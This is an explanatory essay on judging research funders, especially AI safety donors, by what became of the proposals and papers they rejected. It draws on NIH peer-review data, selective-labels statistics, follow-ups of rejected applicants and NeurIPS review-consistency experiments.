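# Auditing AI safety funders by the proposals they rejected

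## Why a funder's successes do not show how well it chooses

Research funders receive more proposals than they can pay for. Government agencies, charities and private donors mostly ask people who know the field to judge the proposals, then fund the ones that look best. Some years later they can see what their grants produced, but they seldom learn what the rejected proposals would have produced. Without that information, it is hard to tell a funder with good judgment from one that had many good proposals to pick from. Auditing a funder by the proposals it rejected is an attempt to supply it.

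The gap matters for philanthropy in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A few donors supply much of the field's independent funding, so a researcher they reject may have few other places to apply, and a misjudgment the donors share could go uncorrected for years. The field also has no agreed measure of success that could be used to identify, over time, which funders choose poorly. Most of the evidence on how funders choose comes from other fields, especially from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

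### How a grant decision is made

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how NIH chooses which proposals to fund. A proposal goes first to a group of scientists, at least three of whom write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The group meets to discuss roughly the better-scoring half of its proposals. Every member then scores each discussed proposal, and NIH averages those scores. NIH often also converts the average into a percentile, which is the share of the group's applications that scored at least as well, so a lower percentile is better. Staff at one of NIH's institutes draw up a funding plan from the scores, the critiques and the institute's priorities, and the institute's leaders decide. The number of applications is large enough to strain this process. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications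 to Peer Review Practices* (2026), more than 35,000 applications were under review for a single round, and most groups would discuss only 30 to 35% of theirs.

The funding line is the score or rank below which a funder normally funds nothing. NIH calls its version the payline. About half of its institutes used to set one, but NIH (2025) announced that they would stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Even in the payline years, NIH did not fund strictly by score. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) covers 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008 for the R01, NIH's standard project grant. NIH funded 17.4% of them overall, including at least 95% of those in the top ten percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. Roughly 15% of the grants went to applications that a strict ranking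 by score would have left out.

### Four cases, of which the funder sees two

There are four possible cases: a funded project succeeds or fails, and a rejected project would have succeeded or failed if it had been funded. The funder's record covers only the funded projects.

Suppose that 100 proposals arrive, the funder pays for 20, and 12 of the 20 succeed. That record is compatible with very different piles of rejected proposals:

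| | Good chooser | Poor chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects that succeed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Rejected projects that would have succeeded | 8 of 80 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Successes to expect from 20 grants drawn by lot | 4 | 10.4 |

The good chooser had 20 promising projects among its proposals and funded 12 of them, three times as many as a lottery would have. The poor chooser had 52 and also funded 12, beating a lottery by fewer than two. Nobody could tell these funders apart by studying only their grants. If more than 48 of the rejected projects would have succeeded, the funder would have done better to draw lots, even though its success rate would still be 60%.

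A funder with 20 grants to give and 52 good projects to choose from has to leave at least 32 of them unfunded, so some missed successes are unavoidable. It therefore helps to define a wrongly rejected proposal, or false negative, relative to what the budget did fund, as one that would have been worth more, if funded, than the weakest grant the funder made. Eight of the poor chooser's grants failed, so all 40 of its missed successes meet that definition. With the same budget, however, it could have corrected only eight of these errors, by funding better proposals in place of the eight that failed.

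### What a rejected project would have done, and what its author did

For any proposal, let Y(1) be the result if this funder pays for it and Y(0) the result if this funder does not. Only one of the two happens. For a funded project it is Y(1), and for a rejected project it is Y(0), the result of what the applicant did instead, perhaps the same study with another funder's money, a smaller version of it, or a different job. An auditor can look up Y(0) for a rejected project. But the table above depends on whether the project "would have succeeded" with this funder's money, which is a question about Y(1), the project counterfactual that no one observes.

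A rejected applicant's later results can make the original proposal look better or worse than it was. One who uses the critiques to fix the plan and finds money elsewhere may do better than the original proposal would have done. Another may drop a good idea because they have no salary, and the lack of results then makes the rejection look correct.

Published error rates tend to confuse what happened to applicants with what would have happened had the funder decided differently. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies that compared funding decisions with some measure of research quality or results. They cite estimates that put false negatives at 32 to 48%, but those estimates come from tracking applicants' h-index, which rises with how much a person publishes and how often others cite the work. The estimates therefore reflect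 what applicants did after the actual decision. Gallo and Glisson also note that hardly any data link rejected ideas to later publications.

How well a funder chooses also depends on what it should be aiming for. Suppose one laboratory would produce ten good papers with the grant and eight without it, and another would produce six with it and none without. A funder that wants to back the best work picks the first, because its Y(1) is higher, while a funder that wants its grant to make the most difference picks the second, where Y(1) minus Y(0) is six instead of two. Unless auditors decide beforehand which aim to judge a funder by, they may mark it down for doing what it set out to do.

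### Four questions an audit might ask

People who ask whether a funder chooses well may have any of several questions in mind, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | What an auditor would have to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the ranking predict results? | Y(1) for proposals at every rank, including the bottom |
| Is the line in the right place? | Y(1) for proposals just below the line with Y(1) for the weakest grants above it, and with other uses of the money |
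| Did the money make a difference? | Y(1) with Y(0) for the same projects |
| Was the decision reasonable on what was known then? | The decision with the evidence available on the day, leaving the result aside |

The answers can differ, because a funder can rank proposals very well and still have a cutoff so high that good proposals go without money every year. The poor chooser in the example has a nearly useless ranking, yet its grants may have been decisive for the people who got them. It also has a strong case for a bigger budget, since 20 more grants chosen at random from its rejected proposals would produce about ten more successes, compared with two for the good chooser. Studies that compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff, a design called regression discontinuity, mostly address the question about money, but readers easily mistake the results for evidence of how good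 the ranking is.

Results can mislead most when a reviewer is judging what was reasonable at the time. If a funder rejects 20 proposals that each have a one in 20 chance of success, it should expect one of them to succeed. That success is little evidence of poor judgment if the odds really were one in 20. But people who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias, so a reviewer who looks back at the successful proposal will probably find many signs of promise in it.

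### Selective labels

Courts have the same gap in their records. A judge finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example of data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = Z·Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision-maker said yes and 0 if not. For a grant, Y\* is the project counterfactual, and Y is 0 for every rejected proposal, whatever the project would have achieved with funding.

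Without further assumptions, the record only gives bounds on the number of good proposals. In the example, 12 funded projects succeeded and the outcomes of the 80 rejected proposals are unknown, so between 12 and 92 proposals were good. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the rejected proposals. The obvious one is that a rejected proposal would have done about as well as a funded one that looked the same on paper. This assumption can fail in two ways.

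One problem is that written records leave things out. A program officer may have talked to the applicant and come away worried or impressed without anyone writing it down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that an evaluation will mislead if it ignores unrecorded factors that affect both the decision and the outcome. The other problem is that a rejected proposal may have no similar funded proposal to compare it with. The usual statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable, because the cases that experts all find easy to refuse never enter the data. For example, only 36 of the 6,830 NIH grants in Lindner and Nakamura's data had scores worse than the 40th percentile.

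Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial way around the problem, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released and have the algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how the defendants still released by the algorithm behaved with how those released by the stricter judge did. Every outcome in the comparison was observed. A funder could try something similar if it had several grantmakers who differed in generosity and handled comparable sets of proposals. Even then, the method could not show how the proposals that the most generous grantmaker rejected would have turned out.

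Selective labels can also hide the proposals that a reformer cares about. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study that tested whether proposals that split the reviewers earn more citations. The study found no such pattern, but it covered only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063. An application with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones would most likely have been rejected, and so left out of the sample.

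### Range restriction

Leaving out low scorers also distorts the correlation between scores and results among those who remain. This effect, called range restriction, usually makes a selection test look worse than it is. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate it with an old example from the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who devised a screening test for trainee pilots. Test scores correlated with completing the training at 0.64 across all candidates, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The test separated strong candidates from weak ones well, but the second calculation left out the weak ones.

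A standard formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of scores among those selected divided by the spread among everyone, then the correlation among those selected is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

If scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top 13% leaves u at about 0.43, and a correlation of 0.64 should fall to about 0.34. Thorndike's correlation fell further. The formula assumes a steady linear relation between score and result, which may not hold in real data. An auditor who uses a funder's grants to estimate the correlation across all proposals therefore relies rather heavily on that assumption.

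NIH's grants are a case of this kind, since 97% of those that Lindner and Nakamura examined had scores in the top 30 percentiles.

### What the scores of funded grants can tell

Two studies from 2015 seem at first to contradict each other. In one, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, among these grants, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The link with citations remained after Li and Agha controlled for applicants' earlier publications, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers were apparently doing more than rewarding a good CV.

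In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) counted the "top-10%" articles from 6,873 new R01 grants for cardiovascular research, meaning articles that drew more citations than 90% of comparable papers. Grants with better peer-review percentiles produced somewhat more of these articles. But the area under the curve was only 0.52, which means that if one grant that did well on this measure and one that did not were picked at random, the first would have the better percentile 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Grants with better percentiles also had larger budgets, and the association disappeared when Lauer and colleagues counted top articles per million dollars.

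Most of the conflict arises because the numbers measure different things. Li and Agha estimated an average difference, which a very large sample can pin down even when individual grants vary widely, as they did here. The median grant in their data drew 116 citations, but a minority drew so many that the mean was 291. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Each percentile point worse was still associated with about ten fewer citations on average. Yet the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity, the area under the curve was 0.54, and 17% of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero produced no citations at all. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly differed from the rest. A 15% difference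 in the average matters to an agency that makes thousands of awards, but it is not much help to someone choosing between two proposals at the 12th and 14th percentiles, which is about where the funding line tends to fall.

Fang and colleagues chose their range because the hard decisions fall there, but cutting the sample at the 20th percentile restricts the range further and would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers were good judges of the whole pile. Lindner and Nakamura argue, partly because of this range restriction, that correlations among funded grants cannot test predictive validity, meaning how well scores given before funding predict later results. They add that institute staff hand-pick the few poorly scored applications that get money, so these do not represent the others with similar scores. NIH also negotiates changes before it pays. It trimmed budgets and shortened projects,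 more so for applications with worse scores, so the funded project is not quite the one the reviewers scored. They also consider citations a doubtful measure, since exaggerated findings often attract more of them. Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH center that runs these reviews, and their argument does protect their employer from embarrassing correlations, but it applies equally to favorable ones.

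Li and Agha had a good reason to leave out rejected applications. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants does not separate the quality of the choice from the effect of the money. The same problem affects the survey by Gallo and Glisson, where 91% of the studies with an unfunded comparison group found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of those without one. The effect of the grants may explain part of the higher figure. Li and Agha acknowledged that they could not directly assess whether NIH systematically rejects strong applications. They thought it unlikely, because better scores were associated with better results over nearly all of the range they could observe.

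This may well be right, but it extrapolates a trend beyond the data, and Li and Agha's own data give reason for caution. About 1% of the grants they studied had gone to applications with percentiles worse than 50, and in that group worse scores were associated with more citations. This could mean that reviewers ranked the weakest applications in the wrong order. A more likely explanation, which Li and Agha favor, is that program staff had spotted a few exceptional proposals in that group, so the pattern is almost no evidence about the thousands they passed over.

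Lindner and Nakamura describe the test that would settle how well a funder chooses. The funder would pay for proposals drawn at random from the full range of scores, let the applicants carry them out as submitted, and judge the results by something better than citations alone. Nobody had done this at NIH as of 2015, and it would mean spending a lot of money on proposals that reviewers thought poor.

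Any such test, and most of the cheaper substitutes, would need the scores of rejected proposals as well as funded ones. In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores, even to applicants and its own program staff. It would still calculate the scores but report only three broad categories. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, objected that the middle category, from the 26th to the 50th percentile, would combine near misses with proposals that need a complete redesign. He asked NIH to publish the full scores of every application, funded or not.

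## Following up rejected applicants

An auditor who has a list of everyone who applied to a funder, and the funder's decision on each, can look up what the rejected applicants did next. This is probably the easiest way to look beyond the funder's own grants. The auditor then has to judge how much they can infer about the project counterfactual from what each applicant actually did.

### From a list of applicants to a comparison

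Getting the list of rejected applicants is often the hardest step, because funders publish their grants but seldom name the people they turned down. According to Good Science Project, an American group that works on science funding, NIH hardly ever releases its data on unfunded applications, and when it does, it keeps the right to veto what researchers publish. Other funders have been more open. *Stepping Stone or Stumbling Block*, from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), describes an analysis of 109,624 applications to 14 programs at six funders in Austria, Luxembourg, the UK and Canada. FWF contributed 15,366 of them, with codes in place of applicants' names.

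The auditor then matches the names to later publications, grants and jobs. In *Past performance as predictor of successful grant applications*, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2007) looked up applicants to the Dutch research council for the social sciences in a citation database by surname and first initial. This method would miss some of their own papers, which the database listed under "Van den BesselaarA" and "T. Leydesdorff", and they did not correct such errors by hand. Such errors mostly blur the difference between two groups if they are equally common in both. They also counted only papers with a Dutch address, which would be a bigger problem in a follow-up because anyone who moved abroad after a rejection would look inactive.

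Auditors also have to choose whom to compare. NIH's New Innovator Award gives early-career biomedical researchers $1.5 million for unusually risky work. *An Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award* (Tinkle, Mary and colleagues, 2016) compared 115 winners from 2007 to 2009 with 120 finalists who had scored well but received nothing. The finalists published about as much as the winners and won other NIH grants at similar rates, but the winners' papers appeared in journals with higher impact scores. In a survey of both groups, only one of eleven comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Of the winners who replied, 41% had had their work featured on a journal cover, against 17% of the finalists, but one such result among eleven could easily be chance.

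Even this careful comparison could be biased in either direction. Tinkle and colleagues left out finalists who won the same award in a later year, which removed some of the strongest rejected applicants and made the original decisions look better. But only 30% of finalists answered the survey, compared with 43% of winners. If the finalists who replied were mainly those whose careers had gone well, the survey makes the rejected group look more successful than it was.

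The last step is to adjust for each applicant's record at the time of application. Winners usually had better records, so their later success may not show that the panel saw anything beyond their CVs. Comparing winners with rejected applicants who had similar records gives a better estimate of what the panel added. The adjustment is unnecessary if the auditor only wants to know whether the funder found good people, since reading CVs carefully is a legitimate way to find them.

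### Four programs, before and after the decision

*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) applied this design to four sets of applications. Two came from the Dutch council, which funded 32% of the 370 psychology applications and 15% of the 301 economics applications it received between 2003 and 2005. The other two came from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). It funded 19.5% of the 668 people who applied for its postdoctoral fellowships in 1998, and 13.1% of the 297 who applied in 2001 and 2002 to its Young Investigator program, which is for scientists who have recently set up a laboratory.

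Bornmann and colleagues collected the papers each applicant published in about three years before the application and in the three years after it. They compared awardees with all rejected applicants, and then with an equal number of "best-rejected" applicants, the rejected applicants whose earlier papers had the highest citation rates.

The table shows the expected citations of an awardee's paper relative to a rejected applicant's, adjusted for the paper's length, age and number of authors. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

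| | All rejected, earlier papers | All rejected, later papers | Best-rejected, earlier papers | Best-rejected, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch council, psychology | +25%* | +32%* | −6% | +7% |
| Dutch council, economics | +28% | +2% | −37%* | −29% |
| EMBO fellowships | +60%* | +21%* | −29%* | −17% |
| EMBO Young Investigators | +32%* | +34%* | −49%* | −15% |

Awardees did better than rejected applicants as a whole, although in economics the difference could be chance. Most of this advantage existed before anyone received a grant. It hardly changed afterwards in psychology and among the Young Investigators, and it fell sharply among the EMBO fellows. The committees therefore seem to have picked people with stronger records, and there is little sign here that they also spotted talent the records did not show. These results could understate the committees' ability to spot such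 talent, because a group chosen partly for its record tends to fall back toward the average.

Bornmann and colleagues conclude that the best-rejected applicants outperformed the awardees on citation impact, and that by this test the decisions were not valid, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The best-rejected applicants lead on earlier papers because the researchers selected them on that basis. On later papers, their lead is smaller in three of the programs and reversed in psychology, and none of the four differences is statistically significant. The paper counts are also mixed. The Young Investigator awardees averaged 10.3 papers in the three years after applying, compared with 6.6 for the best-rejected, while in the Dutch data the best-rejected published somewhat more than the awardees.

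In each program, several dozen to more than a hundred people missed out on the grant and then wrote papers that drew roughly as many citations as the awardees' did, which is still informative. A committee could not have used the same citation count to find them, because the researchers chose the best-rejected partly on citations that came after the decision. For the 1998 fellowship applicants, the count of citations to their earlier papers runs up to the beginning of 2006.

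### Picking the best from one side only

Comparing a selected group with an unselected one would be misleading even with perfect data. Suppose a funder backs four of 12 applicants. The four funded applicants' later papers earn 12, 9, 4 and 3 citations, and the eight rejected applicants' later papers earn 10, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | Funded, average | Rejected, average |
|---|---|---|
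| Everyone | 7 | 4.5 |
| All four funded, best four rejected | 7 | 7.5 |
| Best two of each | 10.5 | 9 |
| Best half of each | 10.5 | 7.5 |

The funder appears to have chosen badly in the second row only because its two weak grants are counted while the four weakest rejected applicants have dropped out. The third row removes that asymmetry by comparing equal-sized top groups of funded and rejected applicants.

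Comparing the same number of top applicants from each group tends to favor the group that is much larger. EMBO rejected 258 Young Investigator applicants and funded 39, so the best ten rejected applicants will usually look better than the best ten funded ones even if the two groups are equally good. An auditor can correct for this by comparing the same share of each group, as in the last row, or by ranking all applicants together and counting how many of those at the top were funded. In the example, two of the top four had grants, while a lottery would have funded 1.3 of them on average.

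The one-sided comparison is also very hard to pass, and a funder could fail it even while choosing far better than a lottery would. If a funder's judgments and the applicants' results both follow bell curves, and it accepts one applicant in five, its judgments must correlate with the results at about 0.65 before its awardees match an equal number of the rejected applicants with the best results. That is about how well Thorndike's screening test predicted which trainee pilots would finish their training.

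Panels may still be poor at separating strong applicants from one another. Bornmann and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Melin and Danell that covered only the top 8% of applicants to one foundation, a fairer comparison. Funded and rejected applicants in that group differed only slightly in how much they had published.

A similar problem affects the error rates that Bornmann and colleagues report. They count a rejection as an error if the applicant's h-index is at least as high as the median awardee's, and an award as an error if the winner's h-index is no higher than the median rejected applicant's. By this definition, applied to later papers, 52% of the rejections and 56% of the awards for EMBO fellowships were errors. That makes about 280 people wrongly rejected and 73 wrongly funded. With the same 130 fellowships, EMBO could have funded at most 73 of the 280, by choosing them instead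 of the 73 it wrongly funded.

The definition also counts ties as errors. Ties are common because these h-indices are small whole numbers, averaging about three. When the two groups have the same median, at least half of the decisions are errors by definition. The false-negative rates that Gallo and Glisson cite come from the same kind of calculation.

### Fundable but not funded

The Dutch council classed each rejected application as fundable or not fundable, information that most follow-ups lack. This helps separate the effects of a small budget from those of poor judgment.

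*Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) examined 1,186 applications to the council, which funded 275 of them. It covered only applicants' records up to the time they applied, because it was too early to measure later results. Funded applicants averaged 36.0 citations and rejected ones 15.6. Applicants judged fundable but not given money had weaker records than the funded group. The 277 rejected applicants with the best records averaged 48.0 citations, but this comparison is again one-sided, because it sets the best rejected applicants against everyone who was funded.

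The council had classed about half of these well-cited rejected applicants as fundable. The obvious remedy for that half is a larger budget. The other half are harder to interpret, because the council may have misjudged them or they may have submitted weak proposals. Citation counts cannot show which, because they describe the applicant, not the proposed project.

The referees' scores assess the proposals more directly. On a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is poor, funded applications averaged 1.62, and Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found 271 rejected applications that averaged 1.64. Selecting the best rejected applications is reasonable here because the aim is to find out how many well-reviewed proposals the council left unfunded. It rejected about as many of these as it funded. The council evidently used other considerations to choose among them, but the data don't show whether those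 considerations improved the choice.

Gallo and Glisson point out that reviewers agree more readily on which proposals should not be funded than on which should, so false negatives are probably more common near the funding line. They found no study that had measured this.

### What became of the projects

A rejected applicant may publish a great deal without working on the project the funder turned down. Studies that follow the projects are much rarer than studies that follow the people. Carter (1978), in *The Consequences of unfunded NIH applications for the investigator and his research*, looked at both the applicants and their projects. But Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, wrote that for clinical research nobody yet knew whether unfunded projects found other money or went ahead without it.

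The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) was a US government program that shared the cost of risky research by companies. Kelley and Feldman's *Winning an Award From the Advanced Technology Program* drew on a 1999 survey of firms that had applied in 1998. ATP (2001) reported that, in the program's survey of applicants, more than 60% of the unsuccessful ones had not gone ahead with their projects in any form.

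If that share is typical, even a perfect follow-up would not show how most rejected projects would have turned out with this funder's money. Suppose that of 100 rejected projects, 60 are dropped and 40 go ahead with other money. Ten of the 40 succeed, and would have done equally well with this funder's money. Any number of the 60 dropped projects might also have succeeded, so the total number of good projects could be anywhere from ten to 70. We can't apply the success rate of the 40 to the other 60, because people are more likely to persist with projects they believe in, and other funders are more likely to back projects that look promising.

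The ATP figure may be somewhat high for academic research. The firms answered about a year after applying, so some may have started their projects later, and a company that hopes to apply again has a reason to say it needed the money. University scientists can also often use their salary or another grant to work on an idea. Still, the survey shows that a funder can ask rejected applicants what happened to their projects, which is more direct than searching for their names in a citation database.

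### Which way the errors push

Several things can distort a follow-up, and they do not all favor the same side.

The grant itself improves the winner's later record, and it can also attract other money. Kelley and Feldman call it a halo effect when an award helps a firm raise further funds for the same project. Both effects widen the gap between awardees and rejected applicants, so the funder looks like a better judge than it is. The size of this bias is uncertain. Gallo and Glisson cite studies that compared awardees' publications before and after the award and found no effect of funding. Researchers also disagree about whether an early rejection motivates those who persist, which would narrow the gap.

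Other funders often support good proposals that the first funder rejected, which also narrows the gap in outcomes between funded and rejected applicants. This makes the first funder's grants look less important than they would if applicants had no other source of money. But these projects are useful for judging the first funder's selection, because a project that goes ahead on a similar budget gives a fair idea of what the funder missed. In that case, it is fair that the narrower gap makes the funder look worse. The second funder may have paid for an improved plan, though, so an auditor should record who found other money, how much, and for which version of the project.

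People who leave research can distort the result in either direction, depending on how the auditor counts them. Suppose four of ten rejected applicants leave and the other six publish five papers each. Dropping the four gives the rejected group an average of five papers, which makes the funder look worse, while counting them as zeros gives an average of three, which makes it look better. Neither average measures what the four would have done if a grant had kept them in the field. This problem arises in the studies above. Bornmann and colleagues had to exclude applicants without papers from their citation models, and 8% of the psychologists and 16% of the economists had published nothing before the application, after it, or both. Reporting the result both ways would at least show how much it depends on the treatment of people who left.

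The funder may also have wanted something other than citations. Bornmann and colleagues mention that committees weigh the idea itself, its theme and its usefulness to society, and that they may prefer women or members of minorities among similarly good applicants. A committee that balances several aims will reject some applicants who are outstanding on only one, so judging its decisions by that one measure usually makes the funder look worse. But citations can make the funder look better at predicting quality than it is if reviewers favor famous laboratories and those laboratories collect more citations whatever the quality of their work.

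### Famous rejections

Anecdotes about funders turning down great work avoid some of these problems, because the value of the work is no longer in doubt. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* collects nearly 20 of them. The geneticist Craig Venter asked NIH to pay for sequencing a bacterium's genome by a new method and began before he had an answer. The genome was almost complete when NIH replied that the method would not work. In 1980, reviewers also objected strongly to Mario Capecchi's plan for targeting genes. He spent money from the approved parts of his grant on it anyway, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Some venture capital firms publish similar lists, called anti-portfolios, of successful companies they declined to back.

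Cases like these prove that misses happen and that some are very serious, but they don't show how often misses happen. NIH turned down about 32,500 of the R01 applications that Lindner and Nakamura studied, which came from just two years. Twenty stories gathered over several decades are compatible with almost any share of those rejections being wrong. Such stories are also easy to find even when a funder chooses well, because leading scientists submit many proposals. Someone who submits ten, each with an even chance of success, will have at least one rejected about 999 times out of 1,000.

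Good Science Project concedes that its examples are anecdotes. It proposes that independent scholars compile a full anti-portfolio for NIH and use the original reviews to compare the missed proposals with others from the same period. The comparison could show whether the missed proposals had something in common that reviewers might have noticed. To estimate how common misses are, the scholars would also need to know what fraction of all rejected proposals their comparison group represented.

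To get closer to a rate, an auditor could start from all the major advances in a field and find out what share of the proposals behind them the funder had rejected. If the funder rejects 80% of all proposals, then rejecting 80% of those would mean it did no better than a lottery, and rejecting 30% would mean it did much better. Even this count would overstate the funder's performance, since it includes only ideas that survived. Douglas Prasher did essential work on cloning the gene for a fluorescent protein, failed to get NIH funding, and ended up driving a courtesy car for a dealership. People remember his case because the work contributed to a Nobel Prize, but ideas that nobody else took up would not be on any list.

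## Rejected conference and journal papers that were published anyway

A paper is already written when reviewers judge it. If a journal or conference rejects it, the authors can send it elsewhere or post it online, and an auditor can later count how often other researchers cite it. The auditor can then compare the reviewers' verdict with the reception of the same work, which is seldom possible with a rejected proposal.

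Acceptance also brings a paper more readers, so comparing accepted with rejected papers mixes the reviewers' judgment with the effect of their decision. Comparing rejected papers with each other avoids this problem, because none of them gained those extra readers. If acceptance would have raised all their citations by roughly the same proportion, their order by citations would have been the same had they been accepted. The auditor can then check whether the reviewers' scores ranked the rejected papers well.

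Machine learning is a convenient field for such comparisons, and its conferences publish much of the technical research on AI safety. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) releases reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected submissions. NeurIPS, another leading conference, keeps the reviews of rejected papers private by default, but its organizers have twice tested their decisions.

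### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
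| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 38%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, although the numbers are small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 62% of the papers the first accepted.

They trace the disagreement to the reviewers' individual opinions. After adjusting for some reviewers being more generous than others, they found that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. The true share may be higher. If it were half, the average of three reviews should correlate at about 0.75 between the two committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One likely reason for the low estimate is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper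 and move toward each other, which makes their agreement look like a property of the paper.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 35% for a lottery, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed. A paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. In *The Review Lottery*, Feilian Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate disagreement at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, and found 20 to 25% with no clear trend. These estimates may be slightly low, because the method somewhat overstated consistency when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

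Disagreement about which papers to accept rose as the committees became more selective. If the 2021 committees had dropped the papers they were least sure about, accepting 16% instead of 23%, each would have rejected 63% of the other's choices. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. These choices depended on how many people a paper would interest as well as on its quality. Still, more of a selective funder's choices probably depend on who happened to review them.

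Many of these disagreements may not have mattered much, since rejecting either of two papers that are about equally good does little harm. The 2021 chairs asked committee leaders about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the leaders called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

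Agreement between committees would not show that their decisions were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on the number of references. To find out whether the scores were meaningful, Cortes and Lawrence had to look at what happened to the papers afterwards.

### Citations seven years later

Among the 414 accepted papers from 2014, the correlation between reviewers' average score and later citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, of which 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. For these, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

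Range restriction explains part of this contrast. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, the accepted papers' scores are only about two-thirds as spread out as the rejected papers' scores. A correlation of 0.22 would then shrink to about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The measured value of 0.05 has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the reviewers may have been nearly as good at ranking the accepted papers as the rejected ones, though not very good at ranking either. Cortes and Lawrence also could not find 584 of the rejected papers. If these were mostly low-scoring papers that nobody cited, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.

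Among accepted papers, other answers on the review form correlated more strongly with citations than the overall score did. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact. It was highest, at 0.25, for reviewers' confidence in their own review, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to judge and to build on. A funder that keeps only an overall score may be discarding some of what its reviewers know.

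Economics journals provide a much larger sample. In *What do Editors Maximize*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) matched about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals with later citations, including citations to papers that no journal had published. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations. Editors' initial screening also predicted them. Papers that editors sent to referees and then rejected drew about 80% more citations than papers they rejected without sending them to referees. Both groups were rejected, so the prestige of the journal cannot explain the gap.

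The same data also show how citations can miss what decision-makers are aiming for. With similar referee reports, papers by authors with eight recent publications drew two to three times as many citations as papers by authors with none. Editors made little allowance for this, which looks like a mistake if they wanted to maximize citations. Their decisions would make more sense if well-known authors were cited more than their work deserves, but economists whom Card and DellaVigna surveyed did not think so. Card and DellaVigna suggest instead that referees and editors were deliberately supporting less established authors.

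### The most-cited manuscripts at three medical journals

The best-known study of rejected papers is by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, who followed 1,008 manuscripts sent in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the journals rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of those. Accepted papers generally drew more citations than rejected ones. Among the rejected papers, those sent to referees drew more than those that editors rejected without review. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

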